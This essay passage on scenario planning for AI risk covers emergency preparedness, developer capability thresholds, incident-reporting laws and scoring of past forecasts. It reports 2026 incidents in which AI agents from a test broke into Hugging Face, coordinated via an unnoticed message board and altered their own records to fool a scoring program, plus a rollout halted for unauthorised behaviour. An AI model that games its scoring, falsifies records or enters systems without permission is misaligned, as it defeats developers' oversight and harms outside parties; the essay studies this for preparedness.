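Other researchers have examined fewer scenarios in more detail. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presents three scenarios for the US government: AI escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and users get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, it covers how officials would notice the threat, what they could do about it, and what is missing. In 2025, RAND published an outline of a response plan for loss of control.

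In the loss-of-control scenario, a company's new model speeds up AI research tenfold. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, regular government interviews with developers' employees, and inspectors who work inside the companies. Their ten recommendations also include emergency drills, clearer responsibilities for each agency, and agreed signs that would trigger a response plan.

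Nearly all of this helps a government notice an emergency or organise itself. None of the ten gives it a new power to shut a system down, the kind of capability that ranked highest in the pilot under the decisive-only rule.

In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government order an emergency shutdown. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports the government's reply that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking a model in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere.

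A British minister's power to order an AI system disconnected probably wouldn't stop a model running in Texas, but an order to one company might be enough to stop an agent in a London data centre. The power would be useful in fewer scenarios than its supporters suggest, but it could be decisive in those, and it is much easier to write into law beforehand than to improvise during an emergency. The law would need to specify who can give the order, on what evidence, and how a wrongly disconnected customer gets back online.

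The government's position has since moved, though not as far as a new power. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised better preparation for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, responded that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

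On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also wants the G20 countries to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. A committee with a named chair is the kind of coordination that takes few resources and ranked high in the pilot. To be useful in a crisis, it will also need to decide which department leads when a foreign company's system causes harm.

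### Developers' thresholds

AI companies turn scenarios into plans through the capability thresholds mentioned earlier. They look for an ability that would remove the main obstacle on a route to harm, and commit to safeguards if a model gains it. Mengesha and colleagues call such rules "if-then commitments". A company can make one without forecasting when a model will gain the ability, but it needs a test to detect it.

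The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels for cyberattack. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The framework requires safeguards before release for both levels, and also during development for Critical models, because a model that capable could do harm before any customer uses it.

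OpenAI applied both levels in 2026. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution, and on 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. It began releasing Astra two days later, but said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. The Critical rating therefore restricted who could use some abilities but didn't prevent release, which is consistent with the framework's call for safeguards rather than a ban. This makes the public's protection depend on those safeguards, as Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range when run without them.

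The attack on Hugging Face happened between those two dates. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, yet the company had not classified any model at the level where the framework requires safeguards during development. Either the threshold was too high or OpenAI recognised too late that it was getting close to it.

Whether a model crosses one of Anthropic's biological thresholds depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Existing types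 of weapon can also do great harm, so a reader told only that the model was below CB-2 would be misled about the risk.

Anthropic wrote that threshold and also decided whether its own model had crossed it, as AI companies usually do. Mengesha and colleagues point out that published thresholds differ considerably between companies and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. A company can also change its commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had promised a pause if safeguards fell behind, with a version that makes any slowdown depend on whether rivals take measures that others can verify. The reason, familiar from *AI 2027*, is that a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one.

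Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks and said that no specific incident or concern had caused it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, moved technical staff to safety work, and began setting up computers that better protect model weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, giving people some time to examine the model first.

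At a doubling time of four months, a six-week delay is about a third of a doubling. It will therefore do little to change how advanced AI is at the end of 2027, and its value depends on what Anthropic's staff get done during those six weeks.

Capability thresholds did not trigger the other halts of 2026 either. OpenAI paused part of its training in August after the Hugging Face attack. In September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. The published levels describe what a model can do, but OpenAI made these decisions because of what models did without permission. A model can be less capable than its predecessor and still be more likely to exceed its instructions, so companies need a separate threshold for behaviour. For example, a company might withhold a model until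 the rate at which it breaks out of realistic tests falls below a set limit.

These halts are evidence against the claim that companies will never slow down voluntarily. But nobody outside the companies could have predicted them from the written policies, and a hospital or a government can't plan around a decision that a chief executive may reverse. Amodei himself now wants the law to block training or deployment when a model reaches certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

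### What the law requires

The people most exposed to AI risks have little say in these decisions. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged that AI users and others affected by AI are the most vulnerable, and that developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies are the most responsible for acting. Lawmakers have so far mostly required companies to set their own thresholds, publish them and report incidents.

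| Law | Main duty | Deadline for reporting an incident | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duties began in August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | In force since January 2026 |
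| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| UK, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Stricter security for essential services and their suppliers | 24 hours for serious cyberattacks | Not yet law |

The European Union comes closest to requiring scenario analysis. Companies can use its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

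A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must write scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies, then model how the risk could lead to harm and estimate the harm's likelihood and severity. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It also sets its own risk tiers and estimates when its models will pass the next one. This covers several of the working steps listed at the start, from projection to risk pathways. But the company decides how many scenarios are appropriate and may give its estimates in words instead of numbers, so a thin analysis could still formally comply.

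The EU AI Act's reporting duties are easy to confuse. Mengesha and colleagues cite Article 73, which they say has applied since August 2026. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in medical devices or recruitment. The EU postponed the main duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will probably have little effect until then. Developers of the most capable models must report under Article 55, which the postponement does not cover.

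**California** defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for such risks and what they do when a model reaches one. They must follow it or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. They can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

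The Hugging Face attack may not count as a critical safety incident under California's reporting rules. The definition covers loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents altered some of their own records, but they did so to fool a scoring program, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts. A government that wants warning of the next attack should also require reports when a model enters somebody else's systems without permission, even if nobody is hurt.

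**New York** largely follows California but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also sets up an office to oversee developers and receive their reports. Mengesha and colleagues rightly stress the need for such a recipient, because a report only helps if the people who receive it can work out what happened and act on it. At the federal level, several leading AI companies have signed a legally unenforceable commitment to police themselves.

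Britain's bill concerns the organisations that attackers hit more than the companies that build AI. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that it would tighten the rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The hospital managers' contractor could fall outside it, because its business is servicing scanners, even though it has a login to the network. The managers can act without waiting for Parliament. When the contract comes up for renewal, they can require the contractor to report any break-in within 24 hours and to let them cut off its login at once.

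## Checking scenarios against events and improving them

At the end of 2027 the hospital managers can compare their two futures, Fast Repair and Long Exposure, with what happened. Separately, they should ask whether writing the futures led to better decisions than they would have made otherwise. If the story of the shared contractor led the managers to train two of their own staff to rebuild servers, it was worth writing even if nobody ever attacks the contractor.

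### AI 2027 after its first year

Kokotajlo and colleagues presented *AI 2027* as their best guess, so it is fair to score it against events. Their group, the AI Futures Project, did so in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* scores each numerical prediction for 2025 by the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. If the scenario reaches some level after six months and the real world takes a year, the pace is 0.5. The group averaged the results by category and put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. It judged most of the scenario's descriptions, such as agents that are impressive but unreliable, to be on schedule.

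| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Its lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench score rose from 72% by only 2.5 points, instead of the 13 the scenario predicted. Revenue was higher than predicted, and the group later commented on the blog Second Thoughts that it had since moved further ahead.

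*AI 2027* describes AI going from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 65% of that pace, the same period would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so it moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

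The dates depend on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, and the group averaged by category so that these would not dominate. A plain average of all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. At 84%, the story would end in mid-2028 instead of mid-2029.

The time horizon got two scores because the group had published a graph with an error in it. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 66% of the pace in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's model. Even the better score is weak support for the story, because a story about accelerating growth can match the first year of data even if growth is steady. The model's curve steepens until it reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, at the end of 2026. The four-month trend used earlier would give about 10 hours by then.

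The group chose the predictions and the weights, and it treated all the misses in a category alike. For the security plot, though, the narrow lead matters much more than revenue, because the committee can only risk slowing down if OpenBrain is well ahead of its American rivals.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about 20 years scoring experts' political forecasts, found that experts defend failed forecasts in a few standard ways. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, they say they were wrong only about the timing, the event almost happened, or they were unlucky. A pace score resembles the first excuse because it measures only how fast the scenario is unfolding, taking for granted that it is. The AI Futures Project also checks whether events are departing from the scenario, but it doesn't score this.

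### The 2021 essay and the 2018 report

Kokotajlo's earlier story, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), can be checked against more years of events. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo expected the world to diverge from it quickly, and challenged anyone who held this against him to produce a better story of their own from 2021, in as much detail.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picks out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and rates 19 as fully correct, nine as ambiguous or partly correct, and seven as wrong. (The post's printed totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024.

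That is a good record for such a detailed story, but the grader spent only about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Some claims, such as "the hype is building" in 2022, were also hard to get wrong.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's earlier essay with him. Kokotajlo had expected capable agents in 2025 and useful AI assistants in 2026, and both arrived roughly on time. But he expected developers to build them by training language models on games, above all Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another. Developers instead trained models on mathematics, coding and web research. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than the essay predicted, but it did not lead to agents.

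Kokotajlo also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. His biggest miss was on propaganda. The essay predicted that by 2026, AI-driven censorship and persuasion would have split the internet into territories ruled by the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. He now thinks he was probably wrong, although he says the effect could be large and hidden from outsiders, a claim that would be difficult to disprove.

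The grader had the impression that the essay's technical claims were more accurate than its claims about society. This matters for security planning because an attack depends on both what a technology can do and what people choose to do with it.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, so they illustrated the danger with short stories. In one, an AI system tailors an advert for model trains to a security administrator, she clicks on it, and criminals get her password. In another, a bomb hidden in a cleaning robot kills a German finance minister.

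The story closest to 2026 concerns ransomware called WannaLaugh. Large companies use AI to find flaws in their own software, and a year or two later criminals adopt the same techniques. Up-to-date computers mostly resist the attack, but older phones and other devices do not. Fast Repair and Long Exposure differ in much the same way.

Brundage and colleagues were also right about why AI would help criminals. Attackers used to have to choose between many crude attacks and a few careful ones, but automation makes that choice less necessary. But autonomous hacking took longer than five years. In September 2025, seven and a half years after the report, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign that relied mostly on AI.

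The report says that its scenarios are not definitive forecasts and that some might prove technically impossible. The University of Cambridge's announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, nevertheless said the report forecast rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade. Readers who learned of the report from that announcement would have judged its scenarios as definitive forecasts.

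### Matches and omissions in the 2026 incidents

The attacks by AI agents in 2026 are a harder test, because they surprised even the companies running the agents. The table compares the attacks with these three works and RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

| Earlier work | What it had in common with the incidents | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Automated hacking and attackers who are hard to identify | AI that attacks without orders |
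| *What 2026 looks like* | AI that games its measure of success | AI-driven cyberattacks, and misbehaviour that people are slow to notice |
| *AI 2027* | Copies of a model that coordinate, and evidence that is hard to interpret | A break-in at an outside company during a test |
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack by agents, with no known culprit | A developer's own test as the source, and an aim as small as passing it |

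Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that nobody ordered. Their 2018 report covered only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine somebody's security. This was a reasonable division of work, because other researchers were already studying unintended harm. But a company that prepared only for the dangers in the report would have watched for criminals without also monitoring its own AI agents.

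*What 2026 looks like* describes a small version of the Hugging Face problem in its entry for 2024. Developers reward a chatbot for long conversations, so it stalls to prolong them. The essay assumes that such behaviour will be obvious and easy to correct once people notice it. At OpenAI, however, about two months passed between the first use of a message board and the alert that led to an investigation.

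None of the four works describes an attack that starts in a routine test, although all the 2026 incidents began that way. But these are only four well-known works, and somebody else may have written that story. Matches are easier to find than omissions, because a phrase like "hard to identify" fits most cyberattacks. Asking whether a scenario would have changed what somebody did is better than looking for matches. A story about a test that reached the real internet might have persuaded OpenAI to run its monitoring system on the tests, but a story about a robot uprising probably would not have.

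### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts whose outcomes are now known provide a second check. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels predicted too low a score for AI on the virology test and too large an effect in the laboratory trial, which might suggest that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical effects.

A survey about 2025 showed the opposite pattern. The AI Digest ran the survey, and Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Forecasters expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn about half of what they actually earned. Because forecasters overestimated the test score and underestimated the practical result, planners can't correct forecasts by always moving them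 in one direction.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, since a forecaster can score 100% by predicting only that AI companies will release new models.

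Probabilities partly solve this problem. The *Brier score* is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecast at the start gave a 40% chance that anyone will be able to download a ransomware model by the end of 2028. Its score will be (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36, if that happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but an average over a hundred is informative, especially when other people have forecast the same events.

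### Scoring a set that predicts nothing

The British scenarios have no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Counting correct details doesn't work either, because the five futures contradict one another and at least four will be wrong in 2030 even if the set is excellent. Marking each scenario separately would also favour a set in which all five stay close to the present.

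It makes more sense to check whether the set of scenarios as a whole covered what happened. An official can ask whether the actual value of each critical uncertainty fell within the range the set covered, and whether any scenario had roughly the right combination of values. If an open-weight model matches the best closed ones in 2028 while progress is still fast, the 2026 set will have failed, because none of its five futures combines those conditions. But a set can also pass this check by being vague. The scenario "AI causes some security problems" will be true in 2030 but helps nobody prepare, so the check should include only scenarios specific enough to suggest an action.

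Planners should also check a scenario's drivers, meaning the causes of its events. Kokotajlo's essay was right that agents would arrive around 2025 but wrong about what would produce them. Anyone who had used Diplomacy as an early sign would have issued a warning in 2022, when Cicero played well, and then probably stopped watching. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, identified the right cause, but the effect took longer than expected. If a scenario has the right drivers and the wrong date, a planner can change the date and keep using it. A scenario with the wrong drivers is a poor guide to the next few years, even if its events happened.

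The managers can check their own scenarios the same way. Suppose no hospital in their region loses its records in 2027. If this is because they installed urgent fixes within a day, Fast Repair described the cause correctly. If they still took 60 days and criminals attacked other industries instead, they were lucky, and Long Exposure still describes their situation.

### Do scenarios improve judgement?

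People who use scenarios often hope that considering several futures will make planners less confident. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that two early experiments disagree about this. In Paul Schoemaker's 1993 study, business students became less confident after using scenarios, giving wider ranges for figures such as profit margins. In a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology students who had read scenarios were more confident than a control group about matters such as the future murder rate in Chicago. Schoemaker's study had no control group, but his students knew more about the subject.

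Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same option is described as a gain or a loss. Scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality of their own decisions, which makes the finding on decision quality less convincing.

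Phadnis and colleagues tested whether scenarios affect people who make such decisions for a living. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which were deciding what to build for the next 30 years. The participants included company heads, transport executives and government planners. They gave their opinions on each investment before seeing any scenario, again after working through one, and finally after discussing all of them.

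In the second workshop, 198 of 285 judgements changed in some way by the end, but average confidence barely changed, rising from 81.1% to 81.4%. The direction of change depended on the scenario. Among changed opinions, 63% became more favourable when the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, and 69% became less favourable when the group had found it wasteful. Participants who had been certain beforehand changed their judgement 37% of the time after one scenario, compared with 71% for all participants.

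That is a reason to be careful about using a single storyline. If the hospital managers read only Long Exposure, they will probably come to favour whatever helps in that storyline, and the managers who were most certain at the start will be the hardest to persuade.

Using several scenarios together had a more useful effect. In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between committing to specific projects and more flexible approaches, such as setting money aside. The share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%. But the workshops had no control group, and the questionnaire showed which options were flexible, so some experts may have picked the answer that seemed expected. Each expert also made 13 choices, so the 351 answers were less independent than the statistical tests assumed.

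Scenario analysis may also help later, when a plan stops working and people need to change it. In the laboratory study *Overcoming strategic persistence*, people played a strategy game over many rounds and had to change their approach to succeed. Analysing several scenarios helped them change, mainly because it made them believe in a new strategy. The effect depended on how well they had done before.

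Scenarios can also make judgement worse. Tetlock reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* that scenario exercises could inflate experts' probabilities until they summed to more than 100%. The cause is probably the same as in the conjunction fallacy. Suppose the managers start with 40% for Fast Repair, 40% for Long Exposure and 20% for anything else. After spending an afternoon imagining each future in vivid detail, they give 55%, 60% and 20%, which add up to 135%.

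Dividing each figure by 1.35 brings the total back to 100%, but it also lowers "anything else" from 20% to 15%, although the managers have learned nothing that makes it less likely. They would do better to write down their probabilities before the exercise and ask for a reason, other than the story itself, for each change afterwards.

None of these experiments concerned AI, and none followed a real decision to its outcome. They make it reasonable to expect that using several scenarios will make planners a little more flexible, but they are not evidence that a hospital that uses scenarios suffers fewer successful attacks.

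### Signposts

After the exercise, planners also watch for signs of which scenario is happening. *Scenario planning*, a forum post about the method, explains that writers attach early indicators to each scenario, and that seeing them should raise confidence in that scenario. This works only if the indicators are more likely in that scenario than in the others.

The lag of open-weight models would help the managers tell their two futures apart, because it is four months in Long Exposure and ten in Fast Repair. A rise in attempted attacks would not help, because an attempt costs criminals $20 in both. Suppose the managers think the two futures are equally likely, and that the chance of an open-weight model matching GPT-6 Astra by the end of April 2027 is 80% in Long Exposure and 20% in Fast Repair. If such a model appears by then, they should raise the probability of Long Exposure from 50%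 to 80%.

Most people would not move that far. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when results surprised experts, "foxes", who draw on many ideas, moved 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, moved 19%. In this example, a fox would go from 50% to about 68% and a hedgehog to about 56%. Deciding in advance what a signpost will trigger is therefore safer than relying on people to be alarmed when it appears.

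Sarma and colleagues recommend such triggers to governments. Besides the one about software projects lasting several weeks, they suggest that if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, governments should reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress. This trigger is closer to what drives the fastest scenarios, but outsiders can't measure it, and companies could disagree about what "substantially" means. Sarma and colleagues therefore want AI companies to develop standard ways of tracking it. They also argue that the right evidence depends on the decision. Safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while policies on jobs can wait for changes in the labour market.

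A useful signpost has an indicator, a level, an owner and an action. The managers might choose these:

| Part | The managers' signpost |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How often any AI model gets through AISI's next cyber range from outside the network |
| Level | One run in ten |
| Owner | The head of IT, who checks every Monday, or his deputy |
| Action | Within four weeks, start paying people to watch the network at night and at weekends |

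The level is low because criminals can tolerate failing nine times in ten when attempts are cheap. The managers would not want to pay for the action earlier than necessary, but they should sign the contract for it now and give the head of IT authority to start it, so that he doesn't spend 50 minutes looking for the medical director.

If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, and AISI takes three months to publish its results, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, the hospital has one to four months before criminals can download a similar model. Four weeks is just short enough for the one-month case, but if the head of IT checked only once a month, he could lose most of that time. A signpost like this comes too late for rebuilding the network, which takes two years.

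If no one is responsible for following up on an observation, it can easily lead to no action, as happened with the message board that one OpenAI team noticed in May 2026. Signposts can also stop working. METR's older tasks no longer measure the best models reliably, so models could reach a trigger set at a 50% horizon of 40 hours without anyone being able to confirm it. The managers should name a second indicator, such as a confirmed attack of this kind on a hospital, in case AISI changes its tests or stops publishing.

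### When people act on a scenario

A published scenario can change the behaviour it describes, which researchers call *reflexivity*. If Long Exposure persuades every hospital to install urgent fixes within a day, its disaster won't happen, and somebody scoring it in 2028 may count it as a miss. A scenario can also help cause what it warns about. Officials who read that a two-month lead could be decisive may decide to race for one.

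Kokotajlo's 2021 essay affected at least his own career. About a year after he published it, OpenAI hired him to work on policy, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The job limited what he could say in public about the future, and the promised sequel never appeared. He left in 2024 and founded the group that wrote *AI 2027*.

That story has also reached people who work on AI risk. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, made a video summarising it, and Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo for his feedback on RAND's review. Neither example shows a government or an AI company changing a decision because of the story. The slowdowns of 2026 somewhat resemble one of its endings, but OpenAI had sufficient reason to pause training after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

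Scenarios may also influence AI systems. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had failed to foresee a feedback loop in how chatbots come to describe themselves. People post unusual conversations with chatbots online, the posts end up in training data, and later models learn from them. A widely read story about an AI that deceives its developer could enter training data in the same way. Experiments could test whether it would make a model more deceptive or better at recognising deception.

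Reflexivity, a scenario's effect on the events it describes, makes it harder to judge the scenario by what happens but easier to test whether it has any influence. Suppose a health ministry wants 100 hospital groups to read Long Exposure. It could choose 50 at random to receive it first, then compare how long all 100 take to install the next urgent fix. If the first 50 take an average of 20 days and the others take 40, the scenario has probably changed what hospitals do, and the ministry will know within months. Some of the first 50 may pass the story on to the others, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.
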